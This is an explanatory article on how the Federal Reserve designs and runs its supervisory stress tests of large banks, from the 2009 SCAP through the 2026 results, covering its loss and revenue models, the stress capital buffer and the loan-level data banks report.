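# Supervisory stress tests: how regulators build their own models of the banks they oversee

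## What is a supervisory stress test, and why does the Federal Reserve run its own?

A supervisory stress test is a regulator's estimate, made with its own models, of what a severe recession would do to a bank's losses, revenue and capital. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and supervisor of the country's largest banking groups, runs one every year. It designs a hypothetical recession, collects detailed data from the banks and calculates how far each bank's capital would fall. The result normally helps set how much capital the bank must hold in ordinary times.

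In the hypothetical recession used for the June 2026 test, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 30 percent and share prices fell by 58 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks tested would together lose nearly $708 billion but that all of them would stay above the regulatory minimums.

Banks can do these calculations themselves, and the larger ones have to. The Fed's reason for not relying on their results dates from the spring of 2009, when few investors trusted large banks' estimates of their own losses.

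### Bank capital in one small balance sheet

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, though people often mistake it for cash the bank keeps aside. It absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. For example, a hypothetical bank with $100 billion of assets might have raised $94 billion from depositors and lenders and $6 billion from shareholders.

| Assets | Amount ($bn) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($bn) |
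|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and Treasury bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

Regulators multiply each asset by a weight for its riskiness, because $40 billion of business loans can lose much more than $40 billion of Treasury bonds. This bank's weighted assets add up to $60 billion, which is called its risk-weighted assets. Common equity tier 1 capital (CET1) is roughly the shareholders' equity. The CET1 ratio is CET1 divided by risk-weighted assets, so this bank's ratio is $6 billion divided by $60 billion, or 10 percent.

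In a recession, the bank might lose $3 billion on its loans while still earning $1.2 billion in pre-provision net revenue, which is its income from interest and fees minus its expenses, before loan losses. The remaining $1.8 billion comes out of equity. If we ignore taxes and hold risk-weighted assets fixed, the ratio drops to 4.2 divided by 60, or 7 percent. The depositors have lost nothing. If the bank had lost $8 billion on its loans, the shareholders' money would have run out and the bank would have been insolvent.

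A stress test is this calculation done in far more detail. The hard part is the $3 billion.

### The crisis test of 2009

By the autumn of 2008, nobody outside the large banks knew how much those banks stood to lose on mortgages, and the banks could not give a convincing estimate either. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, blames the complexity and opacity of their direct and indirect exposures. Investors assumed the worst and sold bank shares, which made it harder for banks to raise the capital that might have reassured investors. Barr writes as an insider, having worked at the Treasury at the time and later become a Fed governor.

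At the end of 2008, the 19 largest bank holding companies all exceeded the regulatory minimums for capital, many of them comfortably, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The existing rules were no help because the capital ratios reflected losses that the banks had already booked, while investors were worried about future losses.

In late February 2009 the Fed and two other federal agencies began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), a simultaneous review of those 19 firms, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the review.

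The agencies gave every firm the same two scenarios for the economy over 2009 and 2010. One followed the consensus forecast, and the other, called "more adverse", was a deeper and longer recession. Each firm estimated its own losses and revenue under both scenarios. To guide the estimates, supervisors provided ranges of two-year loss rates. In the more adverse scenario, for example, the ranges were 21 to 28 percent on subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 percent on credit cards. A firm could depart from a range if it had evidence that its own loans were different. Supervisors then reviewed the submissions, compared them with their own benchmarks and settled on final figures.

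So the first modern stress test was a hybrid. The banks supplied a first draft, and the supervisors rewrote it.

In the final results, the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years under the more adverse scenario. Loan losses would reach 9.1 percent of all loans, a higher rate than US commercial banks had suffered at the worst point of the 1930s. Supervisors wanted each firm to end 2010 in that scenario with common equity above 4 percent of risk-weighted assets, and with tier 1 capital, a broader measure that also counts some preferred shares, above 6 percent. Ten of the 19 fell short, by $185 billion in total as of the end of 2008. By May, asset sales, conversions of other capital into common equity and a better first quarter than the scenario assumed had closed $110 billion of the gap, leaving $75 billion to raise. Nearly all of the shortfall was in common equity, which takes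 losses first.

The ten firms had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. According to Barr, nine of them raised the money from private sources by the deadline. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the price of insuring large banks' debt against default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis.

Investors believed these estimates, although they had not believed the banks', for three reasons. The supervisors did not share the motive of a bank looking for new shareholders to report small losses. They could also see 19 portfolios on the same assumptions, while each bank could see only its own. Finally, they told ten of the largest firms in the country that they needed more equity, which an agency that wanted only to calm the market would have been unlikely to do.

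Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, but for SCAP the agencies published a paper on their methods on 24 April 2009 and the results for every firm by name on 7 May, with loss rates for each type of loan. Outside analysts could compare these figures with their own. The Federal Reserve judged its estimates to be near the middle of the range of other recent estimates, as far as it could compare them.

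According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, SCAP was part of the Capital Assistance Program, which was itself part of the government's bank rescue fund. A firm could cover its capital shortfall either privately or from that program. Supervisors have a reason not to look very hard for a shortfall that nobody can cover, because finding one may start a run on the bank. The Treasury's offer of capital removed that reason, which probably made the test much more honest.

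It also makes it hard to tell how much the stress test contributed to the success. The government was guaranteeing bank debt at the time, the Fed was lending on a huge scale, and the Treasury already held stakes in all but one of the 19 firms. Barr himself gives the backstop a large share of the credit. The 2009 record supports the claim that a supervisor's estimates can restore confidence when public money backs them, but we don't know whether the estimates alone would have been enough.

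### From emergency measure to yearly requirement

Congress made the exercise permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes two duties under Section 165(i) of the act. The Fed must test large banks every year and publish a summary of the results, and large banks must periodically test themselves. The Fed issued rules to implement both duties in 2012. Its yearly test under the act is called DFAST, the Dodd-Frank Act stress test.

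By then the Fed had already started a wider review, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR). In the first CCAR, held in 2011, it examined large banks' plans for building up capital and paying it out to shareholders. The Fed later used DFAST results for the numbers in this review. The three exercises overlap in time and use the same scenario, and people often confuse them.

| Exercise | Who runs the models | What comes out | What it leads to |
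|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory stress test (DFAST) | The Fed, on data from the banks | Projected losses, revenue and capital for each bank | Since 2020, the bank's stress capital buffer |
| Company-run stress test | Each bank, on the Fed's scenario | The bank's own projection of the same quantities | Information for supervisors, with no place in the buffer formula |
| Review of capital plans (CCAR) | Nobody runs a third set: Fed staff weigh the bank's plan against the projections | A judgment on the bank's capital and how it plans | Before the 2020 reform, possible limits on dividends and share buybacks |

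Under SCAP, the Fed corrected the banks' own loss estimates, but with DFAST it began to project most losses using models that its staff built and ran. The current version has 21 component models, and the banks supply the data. Barr's reason for this approach is independence, which gives the supervisor a view of the risk that does not depend on the bank's own judgment. The banks' models are still useful because they show supervisors how well a bank understands itself.

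The hypothetical recession has also changed since SCAP, which used a worse version of the forecast at the time. The Fed now designs the severely adverse scenario so that unemployment always peaks at 10 percent or more, however healthy the economy looks. A test based on the forecast would be mildest at the end of a long boom, when borrowers seem safest.

Until 2020, the review of capital plans was separate from a bank's ordinary capital requirement. The Fed could object to a plan because the numbers fell short or because it thought the planning was poor, and an objection restricted what the bank could pay its shareholders. Banks complained that objections were unpredictable and that those based on poor planning were subjective. The Fed responded in 2020 with the stress capital buffer, which turned the test result into a standing requirement and ended objections based on poor planning.

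### Which banks take the test, and what it costs them

The test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, including the US holding companies of foreign banks. A law of 2018 relaxed the schedule for the smaller ones. The Fed now sorts banks into four categories:

- Category I is the US banks that regulators class as global systemically important banks (GSIBs), such as JPMorgan Chase.
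- Category II starts at $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion of cross-border activity.
- Category III starts at $250 billion, or $75 billion in any of certain riskier kinds of business or funding.
- Category IV is everyone else above $100 billion.

Banks in the first three categories take the Fed's test every year and must also run their own. Category IV banks generally take the Fed's test every other year, so the Fed tested 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

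The stress capital buffer (SCB) is a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

To calculate a bank's stress capital buffer (SCB), the Federal Reserve takes the drop in the bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio from its starting level to its lowest projected level in the severely adverse scenario, then adds four quarters of planned common dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The SCB is that total or 2.5 percent, whichever is larger.

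The invented bank's CET1 ratio started at 10 percent and fell to 7, a drop of 3 points. If it plans to pay $0.3 billion in dividends over the next year, that adds 0.5 points, making its buffer 3.5 percent. The buffer is added to a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5 percent that applies to every bank, so this bank needs 8 percent and has 2 points to spare. The buffer is meant to ensure that a bank that enters the recession with exactly its required capital, suffers the projected fall and keeps paying dividends for a year still ends up at the minimum.

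GSIBs carry a surcharge as well, of at least 1 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the pieces for 33 banks, among them these four (in percent of risk-weighted assets):

| Bank | Minimum | Stress capital buffer | GSIB surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| Capital One | 4.5 | 4.5 | none | 9.0 |
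| DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 4.5 | 11.5 | none | 16.0 |

Fourteen of the 33 banks are at the 2.5 percent floor, two of them only because they are new to the test. For the other twelve, a slightly better or worse result might well leave the requirement unchanged. For the 19 banks above the floor, each tenth of a percentage point in the Fed's projection changes the equity they must hold, by $1 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls below its total capital requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses (Federal Reserve, 2025).

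By Barr's figures, large banks' common equity ratios have risen from roughly 5 percent after the crisis to 12 percent or more. He credits the stress test with part of the rise, but it is hard to tell how much, because the 4.5 percent minimum and the GSIB surcharge took effect in the same years.

Because a bank's capital depends on the projections, an error in a model leads to an error in that capital. Model risk is the danger of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it wrote with two other agencies for the models that banks use, warns that even a sound model carries high risk if people misapply it. The main defence is model validation, in which people who did not build the model check whether it performs as expected and what its limits are.

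### Timeline

- **February to May 2009:** Supervisors carry out SCAP and publish the results for 19 firms.
- **2010:** Congress passes the Dodd-Frank Act.
- **2011:** The Fed holds the first CCAR.
- **October 2012:** The Fed publishes its rules for DFAST and company-run tests.
- **2013:** The Fed adopts the 4.5 percent CET1 minimum and a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent.
- **2018 and 2019:** Congress eases the testing schedule for banks under $250 billion, and the Fed creates the four categories.
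- **March 2020:** The Fed publishes the stress capital buffer rule.
- **December 2024:** The Fed announces that it will seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Bank trade associations sue it.
- **April and October 2025:** The Fed proposes to average test results over two years, and then to open its models and scenarios to yearly comment.
- **February 2026:** The Fed freezes existing buffers until 2027, so the June 2026 results do not change them.
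- **30 September 2026:** The Federal Reserve (2026) adopts final rules on both proposals, by a vote of 6 to 1, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

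## How do the Fed's models turn a recession into a capital ratio?

The $3 billion of loan losses in the small balance sheet above was an assumption. In the real test, the Fed calculates that figure for every bank, along with the bank's revenue and its losses on everything else it owns. Federal Reserve staff feed 28 variables describing the hypothetical recession, and data on each bank's loans, securities, trading positions and past income, into 21 component models. These models project income and losses for each of the next nine quarters. The Fed uses those projections to work out the bank's capital ratios in each quarter, and uses the lowest CET1 ratio to calculate the stress capital buffer.

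The models fall into four groups. The totals here are from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, which covers the June 2026 test.

| Group | What the models project | Total for the 32 banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Losses on loans that banks carry at cost | $625 billion |
| Market risk | Losses on trading, securities, private equity and loans carried at market value, and from the failure of a trading partner | $83 billion |
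| Net revenue | Interest and fees minus expenses, before the losses above | $719 billion |
| Aggregation | Taxes, deductions from capital and the ratios themselves | CET1 ratio down from 12.8 to 11.2 percent at its lowest |

In October 2025 the Fed published documentation for the models it then planned to use in 2026 and invited public comment. The documentation included equations, coefficients, known limitations and the alternatives the Fed had considered. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) describes how these models differ from the earlier ones. While comments were still coming in, the Fed decided to run the 2025 models once more with a few adjustments, as the Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains. The models that produced the 2026 results are therefore mostly those described in the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions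 of Supervisory Models*, from June 2025.

### Seven principles

Since 2019 the Fed has had seven principles for its models. The projections should be independent of the banks' own, forward-looking, consistent and comparable across banks, simple where appropriate, robust and stable, conservative, and able to capture the effect of severe stress.

Most of the design choices below, and most of the complaints, follow from these principles. To keep results comparable, the Fed runs every bank through the same system of models, so that two banks' results differ because of their risks and data. The Fed acknowledges that the models therefore miss features peculiar to one bank, including its plans to change its business, and that they depend on historical relationships and on whatever the banks' regulatory reports capture. The reliance on history probably matters most for a kind of lending that has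 never been through a bad recession.

The Federal Reserve's Stress Testing Policy Statement allows the Fed to use estimates from the banks or from third parties where it can't build a suitable model of its own. The Fed does this for trading losses, which it estimates partly from the output of the banks' internal models.

### Designing the recession

The Fed bases the severely adverse scenario on US recessions since the Second World War. It sets the path of unemployment first, then chooses consistent paths for output, incomes and other variables. Some models need local figures, so the Fed also derives state and county paths from the national ones.

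Because the unemployment rate must peak at 10 percent or more, the increase depends on where the rate starts. The rate rose by 5.9 percentage points in the 2025 scenario and by 5.5 points in the 2026 scenario, which started from a higher level. If a test takes place during a downturn, the Fed can choose a smaller increase than usual. A test that became harsher as the economy weakened would push banks to hold more capital, and perhaps to lend less, at the worst time.

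House prices have a similar guide. Since 2019 the Fed has used a formula for the ratio of house prices to disposable income, which is meant to make the scenario's fall deeper when prices are very high relative to incomes. In October 2025 the Fed proposed guides for more of the variables, while keeping some room to adjust their severity.

The Federal Reserve's *Introduction* (2026) to the latest results compares the two most recent scenarios:

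| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Real GDP, peak to trough | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| 3-month Treasury rate | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
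| Extra yield on BBB corporate bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0% | up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

The recession in the 2026 scenario was milder for output but harsher for commercial property, shares and corporate bonds. Interest rates fell in both scenarios, so neither covered losses from rising rates, which hurt some banks in 2023.

### One model in full: corporate loans

Commercial and industrial loans accounted for $158 billion of the projected losses in 2026. The corporate loan model covers the larger ones, with more than $1 million committed, together with several smaller categories. For most of them it works loan by loan. The loss in quarter t is:

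Loss(t) = PD(t) × LGD(t) × EAD(t)

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults during the quarter. A corporate loan is in default when payments are at least 90 days late or when the bank has stopped booking interest on it. LGD, the loss given default, is the percentage of the balance that the bank will not get back. EAD, the exposure at default, is the balance the borrower owes at the time of default.

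For the starting PD, the Fed uses a long-run average of expected default probabilities, so that a few calm years don't make a borrower look safe. These probabilities come from a type of model that links a company's chance of default to its value. In such a model, a company worth little more than its debts is close to default. For a company with traded shares, the estimate is specific to that company. Most other borrowers get the average for companies in the same industry, country and credit rating group.

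The recession then changes the PD:

ΔPD(t) = f(Z(t))

Here ΔPD(t) is the quarterly change in PD, and Z(t) stands for changes in one or more of four scenario variables: unemployment, GDP growth, the yield on BBB corporate bonds and the 10-year Treasury yield. The Fed divides borrowers into segments by industry, rating and country. It estimates the function f for each segment from past data, then applies the resulting changes in PD to the starting PD of every loan in the segment.

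The starting LGD depends on the bank's business line and on whether the loan is secured, with an adjustment by country for foreign loans. After that it moves with the PD:

LGD(i,t) = f(LGD(i,t−1), PD(i,t), PD(i,t−1))

where i is the individual loan. The reason is presumably that lenders recover less when many borrowers default at once.

The EAD of an ordinary term loan is its outstanding balance. A company in trouble tends to draw on its unused credit lines, however, so for a credit line the Fed adds part of the unused amount:

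EAD(i) = OB(i) + LEQ × (C(i) − OB(i))

OB is the outstanding balance, C is the bank's total commitment, and LEQ is the fraction of the unused commitment that the borrower will draw before defaulting. The Fed calibrates LEQ to past drawdowns on large shared credit lines whose borrowers defaulted.

Suppose a company has a $10 million credit line and has drawn $4 million. If LEQ is 50 percent, the exposure is $7 million. In a normal quarter, with a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 40 percent, the expected loss is $28,000. If a recession raises the PD to 3 percent and the LGD to 45 percent, the expected loss rises to $94,500. (These rates are invented.) Because the terms multiply, raising both adds more to the expected loss than the sum of what each increase would add alone.

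Because of the averaging, two private companies in the same group get the same starting PD even if one is much better run. For performing loans, the LGD inputs include the type of loan, the lender's priority among creditors and whether there is collateral, but not the collateral's value. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, and other business groups complain that the Fed's models are too aggregated and should better reflect collateral, guarantors and industry. They have a point, but each refinement would make the model more complex and require data on how that feature affected losses in past recessions.

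Another weakness is that the rating group comes from the bank's internal rating of the borrower, which the Fed translates to a common scale. A bank that rates its borrowers generously could therefore get lower probabilities of default for them, unless the translation corrects for this.

### Mortgages, commercial property and loan provisions

The Fed classifies each first mortgage as current, impaired (90 to 179 days late), in default or paid off. Five equations give the probability of each possible change in status during a quarter, based on the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the path of local unemployment and house prices. An impaired loan can become current again, but the model treats default as permanent. For loans in default, separate models estimate how much the bank will lose and how long it will take to sell the home, which depends partly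 on the state's foreclosure law.

Commercial property loans have the simplest LGD:

LGD = max(1 − V/C, 0)

V is the value of the property and C is the committed balance of the loan. If a bank has lent $10 million on a building worth $14 million and prices fall 39 percent, the building is worth $8.5 million and the bank would lose about 15 percent of the loan in a default. The Fed also subtracts a discount for distressed sales, which it estimates for each property type. A 20 percent discount would raise the LGD to 32 percent, more than doubling the loss.

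For some consumer loans, the Fed uses past write-offs and economic conditions to project the rate at which banks will write loans off, instead of using the three-part formula.

Loan losses reduce a bank's income through provisions, the money it sets aside in advance. In each projected quarter, the bank must cover that quarter's losses and bring its reserve up to the losses expected over the next four quarters. The recession therefore lowers income well before most of the loans go bad. Accounting rules that most large banks adopted in 2020 require a reserve for losses over the whole life of a loan. The Federal Reserve has kept the four-quarter rule because that rule needs fewer assumptions. It also says that total provisions are similar to those projected by banks that use the newer standard.

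### Revenue

Revenue was as large as losses in the 2026 test, though it gets less public attention. The Fed projects 23 components, such as interest on loans, interest paid on deposits, investment banking fees and salaries, and uses regressions for 18 of them. Each regression projects a ratio, such as interest income from loans divided by total loans. The inputs are usually the bank's average ratio over the previous four quarters, its average over longer periods and one or more scenario variables, such as the 3-month Treasury rate. The Fed then multiplies the projected ratio by the corresponding balance to get a dollar amount.

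Two components, "all other" noninterest income and "all other" noninterest expense, show no clear link with the economy, so the Fed projects each as the median of the bank's last eight quarters, regardless of the recession. Three more require little more than arithmetic. For instance, the Fed projects interest on overnight lending between banks by multiplying a balance by the 3-month Treasury rate.

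Net revenue also includes losses from fraud, system failures and lawsuits. The Fed averages two estimates of these operational losses. For one, it projects industry-wide losses from a regression on economic conditions and divides them among banks by size. The other comes from a simulation based on the frequency and size of past losses, which allows for rare, very large ones.

The regressions rely heavily on a bank's recent record, so a good year raises the revenue they project for it in a recession. In the 2026 test, the models carried forward revenue growth from 2025, which came largely from increased lending. The combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 in the previous test, even though banks had more loans to lose money on. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* show that higher loan provisions and smaller gains on securities each made the fall 0.2 points larger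 than in the previous test. Higher net interest income, due partly to the growth and partly to the path of interest rates, made it 0.5 points smaller. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different sets of banks.

Revenue projections that make a bank look too strong at the end of a boom are hard to defend. Fed staff had already identified this problem in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), a memo recommending model changes to make the projections less sensitive to the boom. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍 reports that, with the final rules of September 2026, the Fed also asked for comments on a new model of noninterest income that would better reflect differences between banks' businesses.

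### The market shock and the failed trading partner

Trading positions can lose value in days, so the Fed doesn't spread their losses over the recession. Instead, it adds a global market shock for banks with large trading operations. The Federal Reserve's *GMS Model* defines this as hypothetical shocks to a large set of risk factors, such as share indices, currencies, commodities and interest rates. It applies to banks in the first three categories whose trading assets and liabilities total at least $50 billion or 10 percent of their total assets. In 2026 the Fed applied it to eight of the 32 banks (Federal Reserve, 2026).

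Each bank reports the market value of its positions and how sensitive they are to each risk factor. The Fed applies the price changes in its scenario to these figures and books the loss in the first quarter, which lowers the capital ratio in that quarter and every later one. It spreads losses from defaults by issuers of bonds in the trading book over all nine quarters, since a long recession can keep producing them.

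For some banks, the Fed also assumes that one trading partner fails. It revalues the bank's derivatives and securities loans under the market shock, then picks the counterparty whose default would cost the bank most. In 2026 the Fed applied this assumption to ten banks: the eight with large trading operations, plus Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, which mainly hold and process securities for others. The assumption accounts for the risk of a large exposure to a single counterparty, which a model of average default rates would miss.

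Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reports that the Fed's 2025 proposal would cut the number of risk factors in the market shock from over 20,000 to about 2,300 and shorten the periods over which it measures price moves. The shorter periods better match the Fed's treatment of the loss as instantaneous. 鲍 reports that under the final rules, banks will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This gives banks less reason to arrange their trading books around one expected shock.

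### Why the balance sheet stays the same

The Fed assumes that each bank keeps its assets at their current level throughout the recession. It also holds risk-weighted assets constant, apart from technical adjustments under the capital rules.

The small bank from the earlier example, whose ratio fell from 10 percent to 7, could get back to 10 percent without raising capital if it cut its risk-weighted assets from $60 billion to $42 billion, perhaps by letting $18 billion of business loans expire. The bank would look healthy again, but its customers would lose credit in the middle of a recession. The Fed calls this "shrink to health" and wants banks to have enough capital to avoid it.

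A real bank would change its balance sheet under such pressure, so the projections are a poor forecast of its condition after two bad years. They are better suited to setting the buffer, which depends on how much capital the bank needs now to keep lending then. Assuming an unchanged balance sheet also means the Fed doesn't have to judge 32 different management plans.

### The 2026 adjustments and results

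The Fed made four notable changes to the 2025 models for the 2026 test:

- For loans that banks carry at market value, it lowered the LGD to a constant 50 percent and assumed that companies draw 65 percent of their unused credit lines.
- Governments that banks rate at AA- or better can no longer be the trading partner that fails.
- The credit card model now covers more of the agreements under which a bank shares card profits or losses with a partner.
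- Projected pay now depends fully on how much of it the bank gives in commissions and stock, a change the Fed had partly made in 2025.

The first two match the Fed's September 2025 decision to recalculate Morgan Stanley's buffer after the bank asked it to reconsider. They could not change any bank's buffer in 2026 because of the freeze.

Loss rates varied widely by type of loan:

| Loan type | Projected loss ($bn) | Loss rate |
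|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 22.5 | 1.5% |
| Second mortgages and home equity lines | 5.5 | 3.2% |
| Commercial and industrial | 158.2 | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | 76.5 | 8.8% |
| Credit cards | 203.0 | 17.1% |
| Other consumer loans | 54.1 | 7.3% |
| Other loans | 105.0 | 3.8% |
| All loans | 624.9 | 6.9% |

Projected credit card losses were nine times those on first mortgages, even with house prices down 30 percent. Much of a bank's result therefore depends on what kind of lender it is. Synchrony, which specialises in consumer credit, was projected to lose 20.7 percent of its loans, while the broker Charles Schwab was projected to lose 0.7 percent. Schwab's lowest projected CET1 ratio was higher than its starting ratio. First Citizens had the lowest projected ratio of any bank, at 6.7 percent, down from 11.2 percent.

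Over the nine quarters, the 32 banks together earned $1.2 billion before tax, so they roughly broke even. Their combined CET1 ratio still fell by 1.6 points, or about $200 billion of capital, by the fourth quarter, because provisions and trading losses come early in the projection while revenue comes in steadily. The ratio then rose back to 12.7 percent.

A bank's buffer depends on the lowest point its capital ratio reaches, which matters a great deal for trading banks. Goldman Sachs earned $17.1 billion before tax over the nine quarters, while Wells Fargo lost $18.2 billion. Goldman finished the recession with a higher CET1 ratio than it started with, but at its lowest the ratio was down 2.9 points, about twice Wells Fargo's 1.4. The rule makes sense because a bank can't pay this quarter's losses with next year's fees, but it also means that the Fed's decision to book the market shock in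 the first quarter affects how much capital trading banks need.

### A worked example

A hypothetical bank has $60 billion of CET1 and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its CET1 ratio is 12 percent. During the recession, 8 percent of its $400 billion of loans default. Trading and securities lose $10 billion, revenue before losses is $14 billion, the tax rate is 21 percent and planned dividends are $2.5 billion. The two columns differ only in the LGD.

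| $ billion, except percentages | LGD of 45% | LGD of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Loan losses (400 × 8% × LGD) | 14.4 | 19.2 |
| Trading and securities losses | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Revenue before losses | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Loss before tax | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| Loss after tax | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| Remaining CET1 | 51.8 | 48.0 |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Fall in the ratio, in points | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Planned dividends, in points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
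| Fall plus dividends, in points | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Stress capital buffer | 2.5% | 2.9% |

With an LGD of 45 percent, the bank gets the minimum buffer of 2.5 percent. With an LGD of 60 percent, its buffer is 2.9 percent, and it needs $2 billion more capital for the same loans in the same recession. Because of the minimum, the requirement doesn't change until the LGD reaches about 52 percent. Above that level, each further percentage point raises required capital by about $250 million, which helps explain why banks argue with the Fed over single parameters.

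The example gives every loan the same PD and LGD, whereas the Fed's models cover millions of different loans. It leaves out the bank's existing loan reserves, changes in the value of securities that bypass income, and deductions from capital. It also gives the bank the full tax benefit of its loss at once, although capital rules limit how much of that benefit counts.

The biggest simplification is to treat nine quarters as a single step, which lets revenue from later quarters offset losses from earlier ones. If we did the same with the 2026 totals for all 32 banks, their combined pre-tax income would be $1.2 billion and their capital ratio would hardly fall. The Fed calculated quarter by quarter and found a fall of 1.6 percentage points.

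## What data does a regulator need to model banks independently?

The Fed's corporate loan model needs a default probability, a loss rate and a balance for each loan. A bank's published accounts give only totals, such as the combined balance of its first mortgages, and two banks with the same total can face very different losses.

Two banks with the same average loan-to-value ratio can lose different amounts when house prices fall, so publishing the average isn't enough to tell them apart. Suppose each bank holds $10 billion of mortgages. At the first bank, every loan is 60 percent of the home's value. At the second, half the money is in loans at 30 percent and half in loans at 90 percent, so the average is also 60 percent. House prices then fall 30 percent, and 5 percent of each kind of loan defaults. Ignoring the cost of selling homes, the first bank loses nothing, because every home is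 still worth more than the loan on it. The second bank loses 22 percent of the balance on each 90 percent loan that defaults, or about $56 million in total.

The regulator also needs to know where each home is. The Fed's scenario lowers house prices by the same percentage everywhere, but prices may have risen more in some places than in others before the fall. Suppose a buyer borrowed $240,000 for a $300,000 home and has repaid little. If local prices have since risen by half, the home is still worth $315,000 after a 30 percent fall. If they haven't changed, it is worth $210,000 after the fall, which is less than the loan. The Federal Reserve reports that using state and county figures, rather than national figures alone, can improve a model's fit to past losses.

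To get this detail, the Fed requires large banks to file a set of confidential reports called FR Y-14. It still takes income, balance sheet totals and capital from a more general report, FR Y-9C, and uses some data from private vendors.

### What the banks report

The $100 billion threshold for the stress test also applies to FR Y-14. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports*, the filers include some owners of savings institutions as well as bank holding companies. There are about 35 filers in all, and they submit three reports:

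| Report | Frequency | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14A | Yearly | The bank's own projections of its balance sheet, income, losses and capital over nine quarters |
| FR Y-14Q | Quarterly | Corporate and commercial property loans, securities, trading positions, exposures to trading partners, past revenue, and auto, small-business and other consumer loans |
| FR Y-14M | Monthly | First mortgages, home equity loans and credit cards, with a separate schedule for addresses |

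The level of detail is easiest to see for single loans:

- **A mortgage:** the property's address, the index that sets the interest rate if the rate is adjustable, and any plan the bank has agreed with a struggling borrower. The Fed's model also uses the borrower's credit score, the payment status and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.
- **A credit card account:** the balance, the credit limit and whether another company, such as a retailer, shares the losses.
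- **A corporate loan:** the bank's internal rating of the borrower, the type of collateral and its market value, and up to 31 fields on the borrower's finances, including its short-term and long-term debt.

A bank reports a corporate loan on the loan-by-loan schedule only if the commitment exceeds about $1 million. Thresholds also apply to whole portfolios. A bank in Categories I to III must report a type of loan in detail if its holdings average more than $5 billion, or more than 5 percent of its tier 1 capital, over four quarters. For the smaller banks in Category IV, the percentage threshold is 10 percent, so a bank with $15 billion of tier 1 capital must report any portfolio that averages more than $1.5 billion. Banks must track this themselves because the Fed does not tell them when they have crossed a threshold.

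A bank may choose to report a portfolio that falls below the reporting threshold. If it doesn't, the Fed assigns that portfolio the median loss rate of the banks whose portfolios are large enough to report. This is simple, but it gives a bank a reason to report a small portfolio only if its loans are better than the median. The thresholds limit how much a bank can gain this way.

### Checking the data

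Each bank is responsible for making sure its reports are complete and accurate. The Federal Reserve runs its own checks, and if it finds errors, it asks the bank to resubmit.

Some errors come from the reporting instructions. For example, an exchange-traded fund's shares trade like a company's, but the fund may own bonds or commodities. Under the instructions, banks had to break down certain funds by what they owned and put all others on the worksheets for shares. A bond fund could therefore be reported as shares, and the model would presumably apply the wrong price shock to it. In 2025, the Fed proposed having banks report every such fund by its underlying assets.

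Banks can send the Fed questions about the instructions, but it has often been slow to answer. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice adopting changes to FR Y-14, mentions a backlog of 89 questions, of which the Fed has since answered 76. Until the Fed answers, a bank is supposed to follow its best understanding of the instructions. Two banks may then report the same loan differently, which undermines the comparability the Fed wants from using one set of models.

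The Fed also cleans the data. It excludes a commercial property loan from the model if the loan was more than 150 percent of the property's value when the bank made it, because such a figure may produce unreliable results. Many of these figures are probably typing errors. But a real loan of that kind would be among the bank's riskiest, so the rule is safe only if very few of the excluded loans are real.

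### When the data are missing or poor

If the data for a portfolio are still too poor after resubmission, the Fed consults the bank and then assigns a deliberately harsh figure. This might be the 90th percentile of the rates it projects for other banks for losses, or the 10th percentile for revenue. When only one field is wrong or missing, the Fed fills in a similarly conservative value and runs the model as usual.

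Assigning a harsh loss rate to loans with unusable data gives banks a reason to fix the data. If the regulator assigned the average rate instead, the banks with the worst loans would gain from filing unusable data.

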